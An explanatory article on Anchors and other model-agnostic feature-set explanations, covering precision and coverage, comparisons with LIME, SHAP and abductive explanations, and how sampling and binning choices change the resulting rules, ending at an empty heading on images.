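# Anchors and other model-agnostic feature-set explanations: how they are defined from data, and what they guarantee

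## What is a model-agnostic feature-set explanation?

A feature-set explanation is a short list of an input's features, with their values, that is enough to determine a machine-learning model's prediction for that input. A model-agnostic method finds this list by feeding inputs to the model and recording its outputs, without looking at how the model computes them. The best-known such method is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors* (2018). People want these explanations because many accurate models are too large for anyone to read.

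### One loan decision

Suppose a lender uses a model to sort loan applications into two classes, "good loan" and "bad loan", where bad means late payment or default. The model is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Each application is a row of values, and the columns, such as credit score, income and amount requested, are called features. The instance is the row for the applicant whose result we want to explain. The lender built the classifier by running a learning algorithm on training data, which consists of past loans with known outcomes. The trained classifier is a function that takes a row and returns a class. A black-box query submits a row and observes only the class returned, not the computation that produced it.

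Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier of this sort for loans on the Lending Club website. It used 400 gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For one prediction of "bad loan", Anchors returned a single condition, a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less. For a prediction of "good loan", it returned two conditions, a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

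Suppose the first rule explains the model's result for an applicant with a score of 630 who wants $8,000. It means that if the score stays at or below 649 and all other features take values from other loan records, the model will still almost always predict "bad loan". The rule describes only the model's output, not whether this borrower would repay. It also covers only applications that meet its condition, so it doesn't summarize the whole classifier. In this model, the credit score alone was enough to determine the prediction at the extremes, while the loan amount also mattered for scores in between.

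### A number for every feature, or a subset of them

Explanations of single predictions fall into two broad families, which *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls feature attribution and feature selection. Feature attribution gives every feature a number for its importance to the prediction. Feature selection picks a subset of the features, and that subset is the feature-set explanation.

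*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method, two years before the same researchers presented Anchors. LIME makes many altered copies of the instance by dropping parts of it at random (for a text, some of its words) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The features' weights in this sum are the explanation. For example, if a model predicts that a patient has flu, "sneeze" and "headache" might get weights in favor of the prediction and "no fatigue" a weight against it.

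SHAP, the other standard attribution method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, before any feature of the instance is known. They then reveal the features one at a time, note how far each one moves the expected prediction, and average each feature's movements over all possible orders. With M features, the resulting numbers φ₁ to φ_M and the starting average φ₀ add up to the model's output for the instance x:

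f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Attribution and selection can disagree completely about one prediction. Létoffé and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, a model with two features that each take the value 0 or 1:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The instance is the first row. Selection picks feature 1 alone, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, whatever the value of feature 2. To compute the SHAP values, we start from the average of the four outputs, which is 3/4. Revealing feature 1 first moves the expectation from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. Revealing it after feature 2 moves the expectation from 5/4 to 1, a loss of 1/4. These cancel, so feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0. Feature 2 gains 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1/4. SHAP thus assigns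 no importance to the feature that determines the output and some importance to the feature that can change without affecting it.

Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading and say the main conclusions of the many publications that build on SHAP should be reassessed. They assume that "important" should mean what it means in selection. The scores 3/4, 0 and 1/4 sum to 1 and correctly account for the difference between this prediction and the average one, but they don't show which facts about the application could change without changing the decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, argue that when two attributions conflict, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each has meaning only relative to its own mathematical assumptions. Feature-set explanations also rest on assumptions, especially about which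 altered inputs count as a fair test.

### In what sense these methods ignore the model

The reasons for treating the model as a black box are mostly practical. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that a team can replace its model with a better one and keep the same form of explanation, or compare two quite different models in the same terms. The explanation can also use features that people understand, even if the model uses different ones. For example, many text classifiers turn words into long strings of numbers, but an explanation can still list the words. Ribeiro et al. also concede that a black box may be unacceptable where the law or ethics calls for exact explanations.

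Anchors is model-agnostic because it ignores the model's internals, such as its weights, tree structure and type, but it still depends on the model's outputs at every step. To test a candidate rule, it generates altered copies of the instance that satisfy the rule, queries the model on each, and counts how many get the original prediction. It repeats this for many candidates, and *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) puts the total at thousands of queries for one explanation.

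The time needed to explain a prediction therefore depends heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues timed the original Anchors algorithm on a server with four graphics processors. Explaining one income prediction took 0.18 seconds on average for gradient-boosted trees and 8.5 seconds for a random forest, another kind of model made of many decision trees. Explaining one image classification took about a minute. When the language model Llama 3 (8B) classified short film reviews as positive or negative, each explanation took about 513 seconds. If a company charges per query for access to its model, the user also pays for every query the algorithm makes.

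Anchors also needs more than the model. According to the documentation page *Anchors* for the software library Alibi, the library's implementation needs only a function that returns the model's predictions, not any other access to the model. For tabular data such as loan applications, though, the user must also supply a representative set of training data, because the code keeps the features in the rule constant and draws the others from that set.

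Only some versions of SHAP are model-agnostic. Lundberg and Lee describe Kernel SHAP, which only needs to query the model, and faster versions for particular kinds of model. One of these, Linear SHAP, computes its values directly from the weights of a linear model, so it is not model-agnostic.

Some methods explain a model without querying it during the explanation, using a fixed table of inputs and recorded predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered generating one very large set of altered inputs in advance, recording the predictions, and searching them for rules. They decided against it because it would require too many inputs and predictions, especially for text. Several later methods do start from a fixed table, including the one that Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva propose in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*. The table can hold the training data, or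 the inputs that a tool such as SHAP or Anchors generated. Someone has to run the model to fill in the predictions, but the person who computes the explanation doesn't need access to it.

### Why a rule and not a set of weights

Anchors, by the same researchers as LIME, was motivated by a fault they saw in linear explanations, including their own. The weights in a linear explanation describe the model near one instance but don't show how far "near" extends. Anchors calls this problem unclear coverage, where coverage is the range of inputs to which an explanation applies.

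Their example is a neural network that classifies the sentiment of reviews and labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. A linear explanation gives each word one weight, so it cannot express that two words act together and instead divides their joint effect between them. Ribeiro and colleagues had published a LIME explanation of the nearly identical sentence "This is not bad" in 2016. It gives both "not" and "bad" positive weights, though only the combination produces the positive prediction. A reader who applies these weights to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to push the prediction toward positive. Each LIME explanation is accurate around its own sentence, but nothing in it shows that the weight for "not" might not apply to another sentence.

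Anchors returns the pair {"not", "bad"} for the first sentence and {"not", "good"} for the second. The reader can check whether a new sentence contains both "not" and "bad". If it does, the rule applies and the reader should expect "positive". If either word is missing, the rule gives no grounds for any prediction. LIME offers a partial remedy, since the user can measure how well the weighted sum fits the altered copies overall, but that measurement doesn't show which new sentences the weights apply to.

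An anchor's clear limits are less useful when the rule covers very few cases. In an example Ribeiro and colleagues take from a census dataset, the model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, so almost any change to his record would flip the prediction. The anchor fixed nine of his twelve features. Hardly anyone else fits such a rule, and it reveals little beyond the fact that the prediction was close. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases, but caution that readers may still apply them too widely.

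Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin first described the idea in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a short workshop paper. Their system, anchor-LIME, or aLIME, looked for the shortest rule that kept the prediction the same with high probability. They tested it by simulation on two datasets, one of incomes and one of hospital readmissions, without human participants. The main paper, published in 2018, dropped "LIME" from the name and changed the goal from the shortest rule to the one with the largest coverage. It also added a new search procedure and a study with 26 users.

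### Enough for almost all inputs, or for all

"Enough to fix the prediction" can mean two different things. In the 2018 paper, it means that the prediction for inputs that satisfy an anchor is "(almost) always the same". The paper's examples use 95 percent as the required level (the next section gives the exact definition). To test the loan rule, we take other loan records, set the credit score to 649 or below in each, and query the model. The rule holds if the model predicts "bad loan" for at least 95 in every 100. Applications unlike any in the records hardly affect this percentage.

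The stricter meaning allows no exceptions. Létoffé and colleagues use the term "abductive explanation" for a set of features such that every possible input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction, and removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee. The possible inputs include combinations of values that nobody has recorded. Feature 1 in the four-row table above passes this test, because only two inputs have feature 1 equal to 1 and the output is 1 for both.

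As the number of features grows, a rule can more easily be enough in the looser sense but not in the strict one. Suppose a model has twenty yes-or-no features and a rule fixes three of them, leaving 2¹⁷, or 131,072, inputs that satisfy the rule. If the model gives a different answer on just one of those inputs, the rule is not enough in the strict sense. But if they are all equally likely, the rule holds more than 99.999 percent of the time, which is enough in the looser sense, and a test on a few hundred of them chosen at random would almost certainly miss the exception.

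Which meaning is better depends on what the exceptions are. The strict one can force extra features into an explanation because of inputs that could never occur, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment, while the looser one can include real applicants in the five percent of exceptions it permits. The strict one is also harder to establish. Black-box queries can't rule out an exception unless they cover every possible input, so a proof normally requires a complete logical description of the model. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues note that such a description is hard to produce for some types of model and unavailable when the owner keeps the model secret. Methods that work from recorded predictions therefore apply the strict meaning only to the rows of their table.

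## When does a set of features count as an anchor?

A rule is a set of conditions joined by "and". It counts as an anchor for an instance if the instance satisfies it and other inputs that satisfy it get the same prediction often enough. The exact definition uses a model f, an instance x, a rule A and a probability distribution D over inputs. We write A(x) = 1 if x satisfies every condition in A, and A(x) = 0 otherwise. D, the perturbation distribution, gives the probability of drawing each altered input when we test the rule.

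The form of a condition depends on the kind of data. For tabular data, a condition fixes a category, such as "married", or confines a number to a range, such as a credit score between 649 and 699. For text, it usually requires a word to be present. Ribeiro and colleagues also explain a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Their rule for "play" in "I went to a play yesterday" has one condition, that the previous word is a determiner (such as "a" or "the").

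### Precision and coverage

To test a rule, we look only at inputs that satisfy it. The conditional distribution D(z|A) describes them. It gives probability zero to every input z that breaks the rule and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. Yu and colleagues write it as a fraction, where P(A(z) = 1) is the chance that an input from D satisfies the rule:

D(z|A) = D(z) · A(z) / P(A(z) = 1)

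The precision of a rule is the probability that an input from this conditional distribution gets the same prediction as the instance:

prec(A) = E[1(f(z) = f(x))], with z drawn from D(z|A)

The expression 1(f(z) = f(x)) equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't, so its average, E, is the share of matches. A is an anchor if A(x) = 1 and prec(A) ≥ τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95, which is also the default in the Alibi documentation.

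Coverage is the probability that an input from D satisfies the rule at all:

cov(A) = E[A(z)], with z drawn from D

### A loan model worked by hand

Suppose a model approves a loan if income is high and the applicant has either no debt or a long credit history. Each of the three features is yes or no, so there are eight possible inputs, and we let D make all eight equally likely. The instance is an applicant with high income, no debt and a long history, whom the model approves. Eight rules are true of this applicant:

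| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.375 | 1 |
| High income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High income, no debt | 1 | 0.25 |
| High income, long history | 1 | 0.25 |
| No debt, long history | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

Four of the eight inputs have high income, so {high income} has a coverage of 0.5. The model approves three of those four and rejects the one with debt and a short history, so the precision is 0.75, which is too low for a threshold of 0.95. Adding "no debt" leaves two inputs, and the model approves both, so the precision rises to 1 and the coverage falls to 0.25.

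Three rules in the table are anchors at 0.95, and Anchors selects the one with the largest coverage. {high income, no debt} and {high income, long history} tie, and the definition doesn't include a way to choose between them. A user who sees only the rule about income and debt would be wrong to conclude that credit history had no bearing on the approval, because a long history would have been enough in place of having no debt. With a threshold of 0.75, the selected rule would be {high income}, which covers twice as many inputs but is wrong about a quarter of them.

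In a realistic model we can't fill in such a table. There are too many inputs to compute a precision exactly, so Anchors estimates it from a sample, and samples can mislead. If we draw ten inputs under {high income}, there is a 5.6 percent chance that the model approves all ten, and the rule will look perfect. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore add a failure probability δ, which they set to 0.05, and state the problem as follows:

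maximize cov(A) over all rules A with A(x) = 1 and P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Among the rules that meet the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, Anchors looks for the one that applies to the most inputs. This rule is usually short, but not always, because a single rare condition might cover 1 percent of inputs while two common ones together cover 30 percent. The number of candidate rules doubles with each added feature, from 8 in the loan model to 4,096 for a record with twelve features, so Anchors has to search for a good rule instead of checking them all.

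### What changes as a rule grows

Adding a condition can never raise coverage, because every input that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. Precision can rise or fall. It usually rises as Anchors adds conditions, and Yu and colleagues describe it as gradually increasing, but the loan model contains an exception. The model rejects an applicant with high income, debt and a short history. It rejects five of the eight inputs, so the rule with no conditions has a precision of 0.625. It rejects only one of the four high-income inputs, so adding "high income" to the rule lowers its precision to 0.25. The anchor for this applicant is {debt, short history}, with a precision of 1.

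The most specific rule fixes every feature at the instance's own value. Only the instance satisfies this rule, so its precision is 1 and it is always an anchor, though it is rarely useful. Ribeiro and colleagues use this fact to show that their search must end.

The argument works only if the conditions fix exact values. Alibi sorts continuous features into bins, so a condition on such a feature fixes only the bin. Suppose a model approves everyone with an income above $50,000 and one bin runs from $45,000 to $60,000. Two applicants can match in every bin and still get different results, so even the longest rule may miss the precision threshold. According to the Alibi documentation, the software then returns the best rule it has, although that rule is not an anchor. Users should therefore check the precision that comes with each result. In one example from the documentation, the rule for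 a prediction of low income is "never married" and "own child" (the person is recorded as the householder's child), with a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.13.

### Published anchors, and why some are long

Ribeiro and colleagues published these anchors for gradient-boosted trees they trained on three datasets. The adult dataset contains census records with incomes, and the recidivism dataset covers people released from prison.

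| Data | If | Then predict |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | No capital gain or loss, never married | $50,000 or less |
| Adult | Country is US, married, works over 45 hours | More than $50,000 |
| Recidivism | No priors, no prison violations, crime not against property | Not rearrested |
| Recidivism | Male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, crime not against property | Rearrested |
| Lending | FICO score of 649 or less | Bad loan |
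| Lending | FICO score 649 to 699, loan of $5,400 to $10,000 | Good loan |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions, because race and sex appear in the recidivism rules. The objective gives this some support. Dropping a condition can't lower coverage, so if the other four conditions had been enough without "black", the shorter rule would have been at least as good. Race therefore probably made a difference alongside those four, although a different set of conditions might have been enough without it.

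For these boosted trees, Ribeiro and colleagues found that an anchor applied on average to 9.7 percent of the test records in the adult data, 4.8 percent in the recidivism data and 28.4 percent in the lending data.

Coverage is smallest near a decision boundary, where small changes to the input flip the prediction. One example is the man whose high-income prediction had a probability of only 0.57. His anchor has nine conditions: country is US, low capital loss, white, husband, married, aged over 28 and up to 37, male, high-school graduate, and blue-collar occupation. Only his type of employer, capital gain and working hours are free to vary. In a real census, "husband" would nearly imply "married" and "male", but the test inputs can combine one person's values with another's, so the anchor may have to include all three.

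*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Seldon, the company behind Alibi, gives a second cause of long anchors in tabular data, which is that the instance belongs to a rare class. Most of the training records that supply values for the free features then come from the common class, and those values shift the prediction toward that class. The rule has to fix many features to keep the original prediction. A long anchor alone therefore doesn't show whether the instance is near a decision boundary or in a rare class.

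### When no conditions are needed

The empty rule has no conditions, so every input satisfies it and its coverage is 1. Its precision is the share of inputs from D that get the same prediction as the instance. If a model assigns 97 percent of those inputs to one class, the empty rule is an anchor for every instance of that class. No other rule can cover more, so the empty rule solves the optimization problem. This explanation is correct, since the prediction would almost certainly have been the same whatever the features were, but it doesn't identify anything about this particular case.

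*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) gives an example of this in its comparison of Anchors with exact methods on ten datasets. The models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features into a score, and they abstained when the score fell in an uncertain middle range. For Anchors, abstention was treated as a third class. The Credit Card data are highly imbalanced, which made most anchors for classified cases empty, with a mean of 0.19 conditions. The imbalance also made anchors long for the rare abstentions, which were only 0.35 percent of cases and had anchors averaging 7.56 conditions.

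The other extreme result came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Fernandes and Rocha used only 3s and 8s, with 784 pixels as features. The mean anchor had 0.16 conditions for classified images and none for images on which the model abstained. They suggest that with so many features, sampling has difficulty reaching complex rules and often returns trivial ones. The definition of an anchor supports this explanation. If D is the same for every image, the empty rule can reach the precision threshold of 0.95 for only one of the three outcomes. Yet the search returned it for all three abstentions and for at least 32 of the 38 classified images. Some of those empty rules must have fallen short of the threshold, so they would be search failures rather than anchors.

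Even a very short anchor can be informative if it surprises the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about photographs. Asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", it answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when the question was about the floor.

### The same idea with no exceptions

The features in an abductive explanation must always lead to the same prediction, not just often enough to count as an anchor. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, took the idea from abduction, the branch of logic that looks for hypotheses from which an observation follows. They call their approach model-agnostic, by which they mean that it works for any model that can be written as logical constraints. It does not work from black-box queries.

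Let S be a set of features. S is an abductive explanation of the prediction f(x) if it meets two requirements:

1. For every possible input z, if zᵢ = xᵢ for all features i in S, then f(z) = f(x).
2. No smaller set contained in S meets the first requirement.

In the loan model, {high income, no debt} and {high income, long history} are both abductive explanations for the approved applicant. The set of all three features is sufficient but not minimal.

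Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, put the exact and probabilistic versions into one framework. In the notation used here, their probabilistic condition is

P(f(z) = f(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S) ≥ τ, with z drawn from D

This is the precision requirement for a rule that fixes exact values. Setting τ to 1 gives back the exact version if there are finitely many inputs and D gives each of them a nonzero probability. If D never produces certain inputs, a rule can have a precision of 1 and still fail on them.

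A small decision tree in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows how small the difference between an anchor and an abductive explanation can be. The tree has three features and 32 equally likely inputs. Fixing features 1 and 3 leaves four inputs, all with the same prediction. Dropping either feature would lose that guarantee, so the pair is an abductive explanation. Fixing feature 3 alone leaves 16 inputs, of which 15 keep the prediction, a precision of 0.9375. Feature 3 is enough at a threshold of 0.93 but not at 0.95.

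If a set of features guarantees the prediction, adding features can't undo the guarantee. We can therefore start with all the features, try to drop each one in turn, and keep it only if the guarantee would fail without it. After one pass, no smaller subset of the remaining features guarantees the prediction. The order can affect which features remain. In the loan model, trying to drop debt first leaves {high income, long history}, while trying to drop history first leaves {high income, no debt}. Izza and colleagues point out that one pass isn't enough when the threshold is below 1, because a much smaller subset may meet the threshold even if the set left by removing any single feature doesn't.

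No feature can be dropped from an abductive explanation, but another abductive explanation for the same prediction may have fewer features. Suppose a model approves applicants who have a guarantor, or who have both high income and no debt. For an applicant with all three, {guarantor} and {high income, no debt} are both abductive explanations, but only the first has the minimum size.

Abductive explanations usually fix exact values, which limits how many inputs they cover. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2025) compares a medical explanation for patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old with one for patients who are 175 to 185 cm tall and 50 to 60 years old. Anchors readily produces rules of the second kind. In the paper's example from a dataset of iris flowers, an Anchors rule predicts the species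 versicolor if the sepal width is at most 3.0 and the petal length is over 1.5. The paper's method widens the values of an abductive explanation into ranges while keeping the exact guarantee.

The exact guarantee normally requires many more features. Fernandes and Rocha found that the smallest abductive explanations averaged 15.76 of 29 features for the classified Credit Card cases and 253.2 of 784 pixels for the MNIST images. For a set of spam emails, they averaged 28.2 of 57 features, compared with 1.24 for the anchors. Anchors gave shorter explanations for classified cases on nine of the ten datasets. On the tenth, Breast Cancer, anchors averaged 2.05 conditions and the smallest abductive explanations 1.69. An anchor can be longer because the method is designed for coverage, not shortness, and because a range restricts a feature less than an exact value does.

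## Where do the test inputs come from, and how do they change the explanation?

Precision is an average over test inputs, so the same rule for the same model can be an anchor under one perturbation distribution and miss the required precision under another. Ribeiro and colleagues don't specify the distribution in their definition, and they choose a different one for each of tables, text and images. The software people use doesn't always follow those choices.

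### Tables: one person's facts in another person's record

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues use a validation set, which is a set of records kept apart from the training data. They fix the conditions in the rule and sample "the rest of the row as a whole". Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* gives the Alibi version of this in full. For a batch of 100 test inputs, the steps are:

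1. Sort each numerical feature into bins. By default the cut points are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the data, which gives four bins.
2. Draw 100 records at random, whether or not they satisfy the rule.
3. Draw another 100 records from those that do satisfy the rule.
4. Copy the rule's features from the second group into the first, overwriting the values there, and leave the other features alone.
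5. Query the model on the 100 results and count how many get the instance's prediction.

If a rule requires age to be between 28 and 37, the test inputs have various ages in that range, not just the instance's own age. The values for the rule's features normally all come from one real record, and the values for the free features all come from another. Each set of values is consistent in itself, but the two may contradict each other, as when the sampler puts "husband" into a woman's record.

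Such composites make up most of the test inputs for a typical rule. If a rule has a coverage of 5 percent, about 95 of every 100 test inputs combine the rule's values with the rest of a record that didn't satisfy it. Many of these inputs will describe plausible people, but the rarer the values in a rule, the less its precision depends on people who really have those values.

If only 20 records satisfy the rule and the batch needs 100, Alibi uses those 20 once each and pieces the remaining values together from records that satisfy part of the rule. This matters little, because a fixed category has only one possible value, so only the exact numbers within a range can end up in new combinations. If no record contains a required category, Alibi gives every test input the instance's own value. If no record falls into a required numerical range, it draws numbers uniformly between the lowest and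 highest values in the data, so some of those test inputs can break the rule's condition. The code prints a warning in both cases, which users should not ignore.

Alibi also uses different records from the 2018 paper. It draws its values from training data, and Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction* uses the same records that trained the model. That model, a random forest, classified 96.6 percent of the training records correctly but only 85.6 percent of the test records. Precision compares predictions with each other, not with the true outcomes, so this gap in accuracy doesn't directly imply a gap in precision. Still, the free values come from records that the model has already fitted closely, and drawing them from a validation set avoids this.

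### Three meanings of "the other features vary"

The loan model from the previous section shows how much an explanation depends on how the inputs are sampled. The model approves an applicant who has high income and either no debt or a long credit history. Earlier, all eight combinations of income, debt and credit history were equally likely. Now suppose instead that half the people in the lender's records have high income, and that 10 percent of high earners and 50 percent of low earners have debt. In each income group, half the people have a long credit history, whether or not they have debt.

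We want the precision of {high income} for an approved applicant with no debt and a long history. The model rejects a high earner only if that person has debt and a short history. Half of the test inputs have a short history in every case, so the precision is 1 minus half the share with debt. That share depends on what we mean by letting the other features vary:

- If we draw debt and history uniformly, ignoring the records, half the test inputs have debt. The precision is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
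- If we draw records at random and overwrite income with "high", the share with debt is that of the whole population, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. The precision is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.
- If we keep only the records of people who really have high income, 10 percent have debt. The precision is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

At a threshold of 0.95, {high income} is an anchor only under the third reading. The best anchor changes as well:

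| Test inputs | Precision of {high income} | Anchor with the largest coverage | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | {high income, no debt} or {high income, long history} | 0.25 |
| Records with the rule's features overwritten | 0.85 | {high income, no debt} | 0.45 |
| Records that truly satisfy the rule | 0.95 | {high income} | 0.50 |

The two rules that tied under uniform sampling no longer tie under the second reading, because 45 percent of the recorded people have high income and no debt, while 25 percent have high income and a long history.

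If D is the distribution of the records, D(z|A) in the definition of an anchor corresponds to the third reading. But the sampling procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues describe for tables follows the second, as does Alibi's code. Alibi estimates coverage from unaltered records, so the two numbers it reports for a rule refer to different populations. Coverage is the share of real records that satisfy the rule, while precision is the share of composites that get the same prediction as the record being explained.

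Overwriting can also make a rule seem more precise than it is for real people. Suppose we swap the debt figures, so that 50 percent of high earners and 10 percent of low earners have debt. The population share is still 30 percent, and the precision from overwritten records is still 0.85. But the model now approves only 75 percent of real high earners. A user who had set the threshold at 0.8 would accept the rule, even though it is wrong for a quarter of the applicants it covers.

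The practical advantage of overwriting is that it can produce as many test inputs as the search needs. In a table of 10,000 records, a rule with a coverage of 0.1 percent leaves only ten real records to test. Even if all ten get the same prediction as the input being explained, that is weak evidence for a precision of 0.95. However, precision measured on overwritten inputs is a somewhat different quantity from precision measured on real records that satisfy the rule.

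### Does the rule describe the model or the data?

Attribution methods face the same choice. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal value, which replaces the absent features without regard to the remaining ones, from a conditional value, which averages over inputs that have the remaining features. In general, the two agree only when the features are independent. The conditional version stays close to realistic data, but estimating the conditional averages is hard with many features.

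Realistic test inputs can also make the best explanation name a feature that has no effect on the model. Suppose a simpler model approves everyone with high income and nobody else. The records also show whether each applicant has a premium bank account, which the model ignores. Half of the applicants have high income, 52 percent have a premium account, and 96 percent of the account holders have high income. The model therefore approves 96 percent of real account holders, so {premium account} is an anchor for any approved account holder. Its coverage is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for {high income}, so it is the better explanation under the definition.

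Overwriting avoids this mistake. If we write "premium account" into randomly chosen records, the model approves only the half with high income, so the rule's precision is 0.5. In this sense, overwriting describes the model, while sampling real records describes the model and the data together. However, overwriting also tests the model on some records of people who could not exist.

The better choice depends on what the user wants to know. Overwriting comes closer to answering an applicant who asks whether a different debt figure would have changed the decision, because that question is about how the model responds to a change. For an auditor who wants to predict the decisions for next month's high earners, it is better to test the rule on records of real high earners. Anyone who reads a 95 percent precision as a forecast for future applicants is asking the auditor's question, but the number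 usually comes from overwriting.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked anchors for three datasets and three kinds of model on the real test records that satisfied them. The average precision ranged from 93.4 percent, for a neural network on the recidivism data, to 99.7 percent, for logistic regression on the loan data. On these datasets the composites were evidently a reasonable stand-in for real people on average. An average can hide individual rules that do much worse, and the loan model shows how that could happen.

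### How the cut points change a rule

Binning limits which rules the search can consider. In Alibi, a single condition, such as "income over $45,000", places a number on one side of a cut point, and two conditions can enclose a range. Four bins have three cut points, so each instance has three possible conditions per numerical feature.

Suppose again that the model approves everyone with an income above $50,000, and that the quartile cut points are $30,000, $45,000 and $70,000. A tenth of all records have incomes between $45,000 and $50,000. For an approved applicant who earns $68,000, the best available condition is "over $45,000". It covers half of the records, and the model approves four-fifths of those, so the precision is 0.8. Adding "at most $70,000" lowers the precision to 0.6, because the rule then covers a quarter of the records and the model rejects two-fifths of those. No rule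 reaches 0.95, even though the model uses only a single income threshold.

If the user chooses deciles instead, one cut point is the 60th percentile, which is exactly $50,000 in these records. The rule "over $50,000" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.4. Even with quartiles, an applicant who earns $80,000 would get a rule with a precision of 1, "over $70,000", but it would cover only a quarter of the records and be misleading about the model's threshold.

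The boundaries in an anchor are therefore not the model's own. In the published loan rule with a FICO score of 649 or less, the model's behavior need not change at 649. Finer bins locate the change more closely, but they also give the search more candidates to test and leave fewer records in each bin. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) mentions a similar method, Minimal Sufficient Rules, which handles continuous features without bins.

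### Text: similar words or blanks

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech. The probability of each replacement is proportional to its similarity to the original word in an embedding space, a numerical representation in which words with similar uses lie close together. They describe the resulting sentences as coherent, which is generous. One of the altered questions for their photograph system was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" (The system answered "dog".)

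According to Lopardo and colleagues, the researchers' official code instead gives each word outside the rule a one-half chance of being replaced with the token "UNK", short for "unknown". Alibi uses the same strategy by default, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*. The original code's README file, reproduced by the software catalog Ecosyste.ms, recommends a third approach, using the language model BERT to generate the replacements.

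The effect of "UNK" depends on the classifier. If a classifier only counts words from a fixed vocabulary that doesn't include "UNK", replacing a word with it is the same as deleting the word. Other classifiers may give unpredictable outputs for a sentence full of placeholders. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that such meaningless sentences can mislead a classifier, but they study this version because most people use it. They add that their results for simple linear classifiers also hold with replacements from BERT.

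The one-half chance of replacing each free word matters at least as much as the choice of token, because about half of the free words stay in place in each test input. Suppose a classifier predicts "negative" whenever a review contains at least one of five negative words, and the review to be explained contains all five. If a rule fixes only an irrelevant word, the prediction changes only when all five negative words are replaced, which has a probability of 1/32. The rule's precision is almost 0.97, so it is an anchor even though its word contributes nothing to the prediction. If the sampler always replaced every free word with "UNK", the precision would be 0.

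Alibi's option for similar words departs from the paper too. By default, its code again gives each eligible word a one-half chance of replacement, and all the similar words on the list are equally likely to be chosen unless the user asks for weighting. Only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and determiners are eligible. A conjunction such as "but" always stays, so it acts as an extra condition that the rule doesn't list.

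Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* explains the same prediction with five samplers. The classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, with a test accuracy of about 76 percent. The prediction is "negative", for a review that calls a film a "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style".

| How the sampler replaces words | Anchor | Precision |
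|---|---|---|
| With "UNK" | flashy | 0.99 |
| With similar words, all equally likely | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| With the 20 most similar words, closer ones more likely | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| With a language model's choices, all words at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| With a language model's choices, one word at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

After the first run, Seldon comments that "flashy" basically guarantees a negative prediction. That holds only for copies of this sentence with some words blanked out. Those copies never contain a word of praise, because the sampler can remove words but not add any. In the fourth run, the language model put in "deeply enjoyable", and the classifier switched to "positive" even though "flashy", "opaque" and "exercise" remained. The first run sampled only the blanked-out copies, so it doesn't show that the anchor applies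 to every review containing "flashy".

Some of the differences between the rows may be due to chance in the search, because the comparison covers one sentence with one run per sampler, and several anchors can be valid for the same prediction. The last run also used smaller batches than the others. The jump from one word to three is easier to explain, since the language model inserted words of praise, which the "UNK" sampler couldn't do.

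### Images: another picture behind the dog

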